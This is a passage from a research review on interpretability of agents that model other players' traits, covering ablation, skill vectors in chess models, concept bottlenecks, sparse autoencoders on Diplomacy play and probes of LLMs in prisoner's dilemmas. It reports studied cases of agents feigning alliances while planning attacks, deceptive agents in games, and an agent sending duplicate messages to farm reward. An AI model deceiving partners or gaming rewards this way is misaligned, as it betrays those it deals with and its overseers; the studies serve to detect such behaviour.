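In a later study from the same laboratory, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) chose which units to remove based on what the units encode. They trained pairs of agents on a task modelled on one they had given to mice. Each agent moves around its own side of a divided arena and has to reach a target (the "nose-poke" location) within two steps of its partner reaching the other target. The targets move from trial to trial, so an agent cannot succeed by timing alone. A joint success earns 4 points, a miss loses 0.5 and every step loses 0.1, so the penalty for reaching the target too early is the same as for waiting five steps.

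The agents learned to wait when their partner was far from its target. Jiang and colleagues looked for two kinds of unit in the agents' recurrent networks. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were close to their targets, and "hold" units were more active when an agent was close to its target but its partner was far from its own. Both kinds were more common in these agents than in agents trained without the need to cooperate.

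Removing either the proceed units or the hold units reduced joint successes. Without the proceed units, agents made 73% fewer attempts. Without the hold units, they made about as many attempts as before but missed more often, as one would expect if they had lost the ability to wait. Removing random units had little effect, even when Jiang and colleagues removed enough of them to match the variance of the chosen units.

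The result for hold units is more informative than the result for proceed units. The drop in all attempts could mean that proceed units help to drive the action itself, whatever the partner is doing. Disrupting hold units led to more misses with a similar number of attempts, which points to a specific failure to take the partner into account. This is better evidence that the encoded information is used than the fall in collisions in the chasing game, because Jiang and colleagues could predict the kind of error from what the units encoded.

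These units still encode a passing fact, since the agent's input includes the partner's current position. The same task could test for a trait such as reliability if some partners always went on to the target once they were near it and others often turned back. A unit that distinguished the two kinds of partner at the same distance from the target would encode more than position. If the agent used that information, removing the unit should make the agent wait equally long for both.

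## Editing a network's estimate of another player, or building one in

Deleting activity, as Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues did, can show that an agent depends on it. Changing an estimate to a different value is a more specific test, because it should change behaviour in a particular way. For example, if the edit makes an agent treat a reliable partner as unreliable, the agent should stop waiting for that partner's help. Researchers have edited both estimates they found in trained networks and estimates they built into networks.

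### Player skill in a chess network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million online games between people. Given the written record of a game so far, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", each model learns to predict the next character. It gets no reward for winning, so it is not a reinforcement-learned policy, but it can play chess if its predictions are used as moves.

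Strong and weak players tend to choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of skill helps the network predict moves. Karvonen trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

| Network | Probe accuracy, trained | Probe accuracy, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

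Training therefore added about 20 percentage points. The task was fairly easy, because it left out players with middling ratings. An earlier probe that had to predict the exact rating was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

To edit the estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. The result is a skill vector v, which Karvonen added to the activations h in several layers throughout a game:

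h′ = h + αv,

where a positive α should raise the network's skill and a negative α should lower it. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest level. Some games began with 20 random moves. In these win rates, a draw counts as half a win:

| Network and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
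| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large drops are weak evidence, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. Karvonen kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal, but reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size. The gains from a normal start are small and may be partly due to selection, since Karvonen reports the best settings tried.

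The gains after random moves are more informative, since damaging a network rarely makes it play better. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the moves of weak players, and that adding the vector counteracts this. In support, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. But the probe has only two classes, so it must assign even a very strange game to one of them. Adding the vector may have helped partly by making the network treat a strange game as a normal one.

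The probe's own direction also worked as a skill vector, raising the win rates after random starts to 42.2% and 24.7%. So the network used the direction that this accurate probe had found, which was not the case in Emneby and colleagues' example.

These results show that a network can contain a decodable estimate of a lasting trait and act on it. However, this network was trained to imitate players, so a lower estimate of skill leads to weaker moves. A policy trained to win should respond to a lower estimate of its opponent's skill by changing how it plays, perhaps taking more risks, without playing worse. The vector probably also mixes the skill of both players, since online opponents usually have similar ratings. Games between unequal players would help separate the two. Later studies of chess networks cite this work, including *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural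 networks* (2025).

### Policies that must pass through named concepts

With a concept bottleneck, researchers decide in advance what a network must estimate and where the estimate will be. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained policies that consist of two parts:

ĉ = f(o), then a ~ π(a | ĉ).

The first part predicts a list of named facts, called concepts, from the observation o. In a cooking game, these include where each agent is, which way it faces and what it is holding. The second part chooses an action from those predictions alone. Training minimises

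L = L_RL + λL_C,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and L_C adds up the errors in the predicted concepts. The simulator supplies the correct values during training. Accurate predictions earn the agent no reward in the game.

To overwrite a concept, the researcher replaces one predicted value and lets the second part choose an action as usual. For example, if the first part predicts that the teammate is facing south, the researcher can change this to north and leave the other predictions unchanged. The fall in average reward measures how much the policy depended on that prediction.

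Grupen used this to check whether pairs of cooks were coordinating. In a kitchen with two sets of everything, one agent in a pair fetched tomatoes and the other delivered soup. Overwriting everything each agent predicted about its teammate made the pair's reward collapse. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change did not lower its reward. In a kitchen with a barrier, where agents had to pass each other ingredients, the change cut the reward to near zero for every policy. Grupen shows the sizes of these drops only in graphs, averaged over 100 games with each of five random seeds.

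The test can miss coordination based on fixed habits, such as the favourite landmarks of Matiisen and colleagues' agents.

To find idle teammates, Grupen overwrote each agent's predictions about itself. The team's reward fell sharply if both agents had been working and did not change if the agent had never moved. When only one agent was productive but both shared a workspace, the reward fell slightly. A small drop is therefore ambiguous, because overwriting may make an idle agent get in its partner's way.

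When Grupen overwrote the facts about a teammate one at a time, only the direction the teammate was facing mattered, even when the replacement was a value the agent often encountered. In policies retrained without the direction concept, the single fact that mattered was whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen concludes that the agents had learned brittle conventions that depend on one signal.

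The same pattern could arise if the concepts contained information beyond what their names suggest, which is called leakage. The network represents direction with four scores, one for each direction, and small differences in those scores could encode something else about the game. Overwriting the scores would also remove that extra information. Grupen tested for leakage by replacing all predictions with the true values, which should not hurt a policy that uses only the named facts. Reward fell slightly, so there was probably some leakage, but Grupen ran this test in a different game.

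That game, Clean Up, is a social dilemma in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Grupen's analysis suggested that one agent timed its runs to the apples using two concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction another agent was facing. The second agent did the cleaning, so the first was using information about a cooperator to exploit that cooperator. Neither concept is a lasting trait, and Grupen's policies had no memory, so they couldn't collect evidence of one.

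### An opponent's strategy as a concept

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, included a property closer to a hidden trait, the opposing team's strategy. They trained a team of defenders to keep attackers away from a goal. In each game, the attackers approached from the left, approached from the right or moved at random. The defenders' input did not state this strategy, so their network, which had a memory, learned to predict it as one of its concepts. In simulated games with two players on each side, the prediction was right about 93% of the time.

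When the researchers overwrote the estimate of the opponents' strategy as "left" or "right" throughout a simulated game, the defenders moved to the corresponding side. This is more specific evidence than a change in win rate, because the estimate determined which way the defenders moved.

Some of their policies also had a residual, a second channel that carries information outside the named concepts. The researchers adjusted the residual during training so that it would not correlate with the concepts. They then tested the policies on real robots, with 20 games per policy:

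| Policy | Wins in simulation | Wins with robots | Robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five types of concept, no residual | 83% | 25% | 95% |
| Three types of concept, with residual | 51% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | 35% | – |

Correcting the concepts restored the first policy almost completely, so its errors on the robots came mainly from its concept predictions rather than from how it used them. The second policy did not improve, possibly because it lacked concepts for the opponents' position and orientation rather than because of its residual. When the researchers corrected only the three concept types that both policies shared, the first policy also failed, with a 20% win rate.

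The simulation results are better evidence that useful information bypassed the concepts. Policies with the same three types of concept won 23% of games without a residual and 51% with one, though results with the residual varied widely between training runs.

Correcting the strategy also helped. The first policy won 60% of robot games with every other concept corrected, and 95% with the strategy corrected too. Correcting only position and orientation gave 80%, so correcting more concepts did not always help, though with 20 games the difference between 80% and 60% could easily be chance. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses both partial corrections and leakage.

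### Concepts without labels

All these policies need someone to choose the concepts and supply their correct values. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that most concept-bottleneck work assumes concepts that are easy to perceive, which cooperativeness is not. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses human-like concepts of cooperation to divide credit among teammates. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of authors, learns concepts without labels and names them afterwards.

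In this method, each agent's memory feeds a fixed number of concept slots. For each slot, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and one for its being absent, c⁻, then mixes them by an estimated probability p:

c = pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻.

Another network combines all the agents' concepts into a summary of the whole situation. The agent then weights each of its concepts by relevance to this summary and to its teammates' concepts, and the weighted sum determines the value of each action. Besides the usual loss for predicting reward, training includes losses for reconstructing the agent's observation, reconstructing the overall state of the game and predicting the next concepts. The agent also receives an exploration bonus based on its errors in predicting the next concepts.

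Sun and colleagues name a concept by measuring how strongly it affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation. For example, they name a concept after an enemy unit if it mostly affects the reconstruction of that unit. This method could not identify a concept as a partner's cooperativeness, because cooperativeness is not part of any observation.

Both c⁺ and c⁻ also depend on the agent's memory, so fixing p would not stop other information from passing through the slot. Sun and colleagues report no overwriting test in their main text. They instead describe one battle in which an agent first divided its attention almost evenly between two teammates, at 0.502 and 0.498, and the weight it gave to a teammate attacking an important target later rose to 0.541. This is a small change in a single example, and a weight does not show what would happen without the concept.

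*Prism* (2026), a study of agents that play Go, shows why such a test matters. The study replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. For the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, the win rate fell by 9.4 points. For another concept, active in only 15.4% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%.

### A running estimate of cooperativeness

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a built-in estimate of how cooperative the other player is in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents are hand-built probabilistic models, not trained networks. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

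The agent considers many possible descriptions of its opponent. Each one gives a probability of cooperation,

P = σ(b(α + ρf + s)),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The cooperation bias α is a general tendency to cooperate. Reciprocity ρ measures how strongly the opponent responds to f, which is +1 if the agent cooperated on its previous move and −1 if it defected. The term s reflects how much the opponent values the agent's payoff, and b sets how consistent its choices are. After each round, the agent gives more weight to the descriptions that made the opponent's action likely, much as Baumann proposed.

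A separate setting, w, determines how much the agent values its partner's payoff relative to its own. The researchers could switch the running estimate on or off without changing w. With the estimate off, the agent used a simpler prediction based on past play.

With w at 0, the players never cooperated mutually, whether the estimate was on or off. With the estimate on and w at 0.6 for both players, they cooperated in 95% of rounds. In another test, with the partner's w fixed at 0.7, the largest gain from the estimate was 46.9% to 52.8%. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that better prediction helps modestly but cannot replace concern for the other player.

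The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose the agent considers only the current round and expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. Cooperating costs the agent 1 + q on average and gains its partner 4 − q. The agent's preference for cooperating is therefore

−(1 − w)(1 + q) + w(4 − q) = 5w − 1 − q.

If w is 0, this is negative for every q, so no estimate could make the agent prefer cooperation. If w is 0.6, it is positive for every q. An agent with w = 0.6 cooperated in at least 97% of rounds with a partner that always defected. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, yet earned nothing while its partner earned 5 per round.

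The estimate can change the preferred action only when w is between 0.2 and 0.4, and there it can matter a great deal. The next figures are the share of rounds in which two agents with the same w both cooperated:

| w | Estimate off | Estimate on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The gain of 24.5 percentage points at w = 0.4 is substantial, and its cause may be unexpected. In the formula, a higher q makes cooperation less attractive, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The figures fit the formula if the simpler prediction was too optimistic about the partner and the running estimate corrected it. The agents would then have cooperated more because they expected less cooperation. But the running estimate also came with a bonus for actions likely to reveal how much the partner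 cares, and the researchers did not test that bonus separately.

The gain was probably smaller with the fixed partner because that partner nearly always cooperated, and the simpler prediction seems to have been close to this already. The baseline is uncertain, though. With w at 0.2, the same partner and the estimate turned off, the reported rate of mutual cooperation was 1.8% in one experiment and 49.1% in another. The formula gives almost exactly these figures if the agent expects cooperation in the first experiment and defection in the second (using b = 4, a value from the researchers' other simulations). If that is the explanation, the difference in prediction alone changed mutual cooperation by about 47 percentage points.

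The estimate has another role when agents plan further ahead. With w at 0.3, agents that planned one round ahead cooperated 47.0% of the time with a partner that copied their last move. Agents that planned two rounds ahead cooperated 94.7% of the time, because cooperating now made the partner cooperate next. Even a purely selfish agent should do this, because cooperating lowers its payoff by at most 2 in the current round but raises the most it can get in the next round from 1 to 5.

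An agent can therefore recognize that a partner is cooperative without acting cooperatively itself. It may use the same estimate to support the partner or to exploit it, depending on what it values and how far ahead it plans. Evidence from a probe that a policy encodes its partners' cooperativeness would not be enough to predict how the policy treats them.

### Found and built-in estimates

Researchers know where a built-in estimate is and what it is supposed to mean, which is its main advantage. Karvonen had to search for the skill estimate and still could not be sure what else the vector changed. But a built-in estimate's label can also mislead. When Albarracin and colleagues' agent faced the partner with a w of 0.7, it inferred a strongly positive cooperation bias, although that partner cooperated because it valued the agent's payoff. If both players always cooperate, bias, reciprocity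 and concern for the other appear only as a sum, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

The main disadvantage of building in an estimate is that it can change the policy under study. Grupen's policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones when the concept loss had a weight λ of 0.5 or less. Performance fell when λ was above 0.75, and from 5 upwards it collapsed in all but the simplest kitchen. Even policies that earn equal reward can behave differently. The concept loss also makes the network encode a fact whether or not it helps the network earn reward. A bottleneck can therefore help show how a policy uses an estimate, but not whether reward alone would have produced one. This is a good reason to study ordinary trained networks without altering their design, as Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend in *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement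 Learning*.

Leakage would be a particular risk for a trait measured on a continuous scale. Suppose the first part of a planner's network can pass only one number per player to the second part, an estimate of that player's cooperativeness. If a player's true value is 0.8, the first part could output 0.81 after the player cooperates and 0.79 after a defection. The estimate would be almost perfect, but the second part could still recover the player's latest choice from it. Overwriting the number with 0.2 would remove both pieces of information, so a change in the planner's recommendations would not show which one it had used.

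Rounding to one decimal place would remove the hidden signal in this example. A more general approach is to penalise any extra information in the concepts during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) did this for image classifiers, whose accuracy then rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. For a planner, researchers could also give the latest choice its own slot and overwrite it separately from the cooperativeness slot. If changing only the cooperativeness slot altered which links the planner recommended cutting, the latest choice could not explain the result.

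## Language-model agents trained or tested in multi-agent games

An agent built on a language model learns about other players from text, such as a list of past moves or a message from a rival. That text may state the trait a researcher wants to decode, or make it easy to guess. The input baseline is therefore a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the same text as the model but none of its activations.

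### Sparse autoencoders and Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory, negotiate freely and can break their promises. They trained Qwen3-235B mainly by giving it 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained and taking away 1 for each it lost. It also earned 0.02 points for most messages it sent. They trained it twice, for 3,200 games each time. The model improved in one run but not the other, and most of their analysis uses 900 games from the successful run.

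Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x holds the activations for one token (a word or part of a word), z holds the features, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A second layer reconstructs x from z. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of z, so only a few features are active for any token. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as royal titles. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, unlike a probe, but researchers then have to work out what each feature means.

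Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3 but gave the game transcripts to a different model, Gemma 3, and applied a ready-made autoencoder with about 262,000 features to Gemma 3's layer 31. The features therefore describe the text that the agent wrote and are not evidence of what Qwen3's own activations encode about the other powers. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) used an autoencoder on the model that was playing and added chosen features to its activations, but the aim was to change the player's own cooperation, not its estimate of how cooperative others were.

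### From features to hypotheses

Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity in the agent's output rose or fell during training. A language model then described each feature from examples, rated how interesting and consistent it was, and grouped features with similar descriptions. The researchers call this Meta-Autointerp. One group captured the agent's growing habit of posing as Napoleon and using imperial titles.

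In parallel, one language model summarised each game and then each batch of games. A second model used the batch summaries to generate hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour had changed. This method found broad shifts in strategy, such as a growing focus on opposing Germany, while the autoencoder found more local habits, such as issuing ultimatums.

One feature responded to words like "alliance" and "cooperation". Another responded when the agent proposed pacts to powers it was secretly planning to attack, so counting cooperative words would be a poor measure of how cooperative this agent was.

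Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. In a separate automated test, language models received two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to identify which was which. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Passed automated test |
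|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The automated test was partly circular. When a behaviour was supposed to increase, the late excerpt came from text where the feature was active, while the early one was random. A judge who looked for the behaviour would therefore be right even if it was equally common throughout training. With two random excerpts, the average gain from feature hypotheses was 7 percentage points instead of 8, so the selection may have mattered little, but both gains are modest. Yan and colleagues' criterion for a pass is also unclear, because the examples they list for single features and summaries have p-values from 0.07 to 0.75.

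### Hypotheses that misled people

The researchers then gave the same task to 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from grouped features and 6 from summaries. Without a hypothesis, people were right about 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With one, the results varied widely:

| Hypothesis about how the agent changed | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into spheres of influence | Features | 100% |
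| Focuses more on opposing Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Builds coalitions | Features | 75% |
| Offers reciprocal exchanges | Features | 46% |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | Features | 33% |
| Deceives other powers more | Summaries | 25% |
| Has less trouble with its tools | Summaries | 0% |

Accuracy was below the baseline for 10 of the 18 hypotheses, including five of the six from summaries, the source the developers had rated most helpful. A hypothesis can be true of the whole training run and still mislead a reader if neither excerpt contains the behaviour. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly negotiated in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, and several of the pairs shown with it contained no foreign-language negotiation.

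The individual figures are imprecise because there were only 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis, and some of those came from people who had not yet seen the hypothesis. Yan and colleagues also seem to have compared every hypothesis with the same overall baseline of 48%, so some of the differences may come from how difficult the excerpts were. The more reliable finding is that experts' ratings were a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would help anyone.

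### Using the features as advice

To test whether the features could improve play, the researchers added ten behaviours from the grouped features, including coalition building and reciprocal exchange, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 under the ordinary instructions to 43.65, an increase of 14.2%.

Yan and colleagues report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006 for this difference, but describe only ten games per condition. If the published spreads (8.06 and 2.24) are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give t ≈ 2.06 and a p-value slightly above 0.05. The reported values would fit twenty games per condition. The evidence for an improvement may therefore be weaker than reported.

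The test also changed the prompt, not the activations. Any ten sensible tips might have helped, so a fair control would have included tips of similar length from another source. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several features at once, studied one environment and few training runs, and left causal relationships and the model's internals largely untested.

The features were also useful for monitoring. Twenty of them together distinguished the successful run from the unsuccessful one as early as the sixth batch, three batches before the rewards diverged. Most of this signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the agent was correctly using the command that ends a phase of the game. Counting that command in the transcripts might have worked just as well. The researchers did use simple text matching to confirm another finding, that the agent had begun sending duplicate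 messages, which earned reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which did not.

### Probing for an opponent's type

Sobotka and colleagues' study is closer to the question of hidden traits, because they probed the model that was playing. Their prompt lists the moves so far and describes two possible types of opponent. For example, one type might play action A with probability 0.28 and the other with 0.63. The label is the opponent's true type, so guessing would be right half the time. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and used separate validation data to pick the layer, which was layer 60 for Llama 3.1 70B.

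The probes were more than 75% accurate on the two larger models, Llama and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds. It was sometimes near chance when the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to infer how each would play.

The baseline probe on the raw game record stayed near chance for the opponent's type because of how the researchers set up the games. If the two types play A with probabilities p and q, then after m plays of A and n of B, the log odds in favour of the first type are

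m log(p/q) + n log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

assuming the types were equally likely at the start. With fixed p and q, as in the earlier example of two kinds of neighbour, a linear probe can compute this from the raw record. Sobotka and colleagues drew new values for each game, so the classifier had to multiply the counts by numbers that kept changing, which a linear probe cannot do.

The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's weights to its activations, to change its estimate of how often the opponent played each action. In about 70% of trials, this moved the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really played that way, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is some evidence that the model uses the estimate. However, the raw-record baseline decoded these action frequencies nearly as well as the probe did. The evidence that the model had done some computing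 was stronger for the opponent's type, which the researchers did not steer.

The models also used the information poorly. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the decoded mix of actions would have earned more than the model's own play. One cause was a bias toward certain letters. Llama usually chose the best reply when it was labelled A, but did so much less reliably when it was labelled B.

### Text-only baselines and the word "cooperate"

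*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the prompt's words and word pairs as its text-only baseline, and requires a probe to beat both this classifier and always predicting the most common class.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment shows why such a baseline is needed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 prompts with invented histories. The opponent had always defected in half of them and always cooperated in the other half. A probe identified the history with 100% accuracy at every layer, but searching the prompt for the opponent's last move would be just as accurate. The researchers point out that the result shows the activations contain the opponent's action, but doesn't show that the model can track an opponent with a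 mixed record.

A direction at layer 22 also controlled the model's own choice. Fixing the activity along it at a single position moved the model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. But the cooperative pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". A direction associated with cooperation may therefore be tied to a word rather than to what the action does to the other player.

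A probe for an opponent's cooperativeness could be detecting the words "cooperate" and "defect" rather than how the opponent plays. To check, researchers could train the probe on games that use those words, then test it on games with neutral labels, where only the payoffs reveal which action is cooperative. Sobotka and colleagues avoided the problem by calling the actions A and B, and got similar results with Z and Y. But they drew the payoffs at random, so an opponent that often played A was not necessarily cooperative.

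Beating a text-only baseline is not always enough. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma-3-12B exchange messages while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told some agents that they could deceive their opponent, and a random error reversed 10% of all moves. For these deceptive agents, the researchers tried to predict whether an agent that had promised to cooperate really meant to:

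| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations at layer 32 of 48 | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 |
| The agent's message | 0.65 |
| The agent's private reasoning | 0.50 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers recorded the activations as the agent declared its move, so the probe could succeed by detecting the declaration itself. The comparison also included only 25 cases in which the agent meant to cooperate but an error reversed its move. In addition, the probe predicted the agent's own intention rather than a property of its opponent. A more useful test would probe the other player's activations for whether it was facing a deceptive agent, and compare the result with a classifier trained on the moves and messages that player had received.

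### Written reasoning as a second source

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare a probe's results with the written reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models should act or hold back, found that probes beat a text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, but substantially afterwards. It attributes the gain to information that arises during reasoning. But the text classifier was trained on the prompt, while the activations after reasoning also reflect everything the model has just written. If the reasoning includes the sentence "the opponent always cooperates", a probe may only be detecting that sentence. A fair baseline for probes applied after reasoning is a classifier that also receives the reasoning.

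Sobotka and colleagues also asked their models directly about hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or private card. The models' answers were less accurate than the probes' predictions in four of five cases. Part of this gap may exist because the probes were trained on many labelled games and the models were not. Newer models that reasoned in writing before answering were much more accurate.

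*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model's answers through its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers interrupted it with two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it was facing and one about what it would do. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and did not train a probe.

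| Opponent | Identified, before reasoning | Identified, after | Best action, before reasoning | Best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The "best action" columns give the average probability of the action that earns most in the long run. Averaged over the five opponents, correct identification rose from 30% to 56%, where guessing would give 20%. Some errors were unavoidable because, as in Weis and colleagues' games, some opponents behave identically until the model defects.

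The action columns are less encouraging, because reasoning mostly made the model defect more, whoever it was facing. Defecting is best against the opponents that always cooperate, always defect or play at random, while cooperating is best against the one that copies. The figures therefore imply that before reasoning, the model's probability of cooperating was between 66% and 73% against all four. After reasoning, it fell to between 6% and 17% against the first three, where defecting more happened to be right, and to 35% against the copier.

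The model's answer about the opponent still seems to have influenced its action. Changes in that answer tended to come before changes in the intended action, and the model was more likely to cooperate when it correctly identified the copier. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copier that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier in the reasoning. A researcher who probed only at the end would miss this and might conclude that the model had never considered the right answer.

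The multiple-choice question lists the five types, so it may prompt the model to consider possibilities it had not been tracking. As a partial check, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely later in the output. In one game against the copier, "exploit" appeared among these words 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words like "exploit" were most common against opponents that cooperate always or at random, and least common against the one that always defects. They may reflect the model's chance to exploit a cooperative player as much as its risk of being exploited. The researchers suggest removing such concepts from the activations when the model settles on an opponent type, to see whether it reconsiders, but they have not yet run that experiment.
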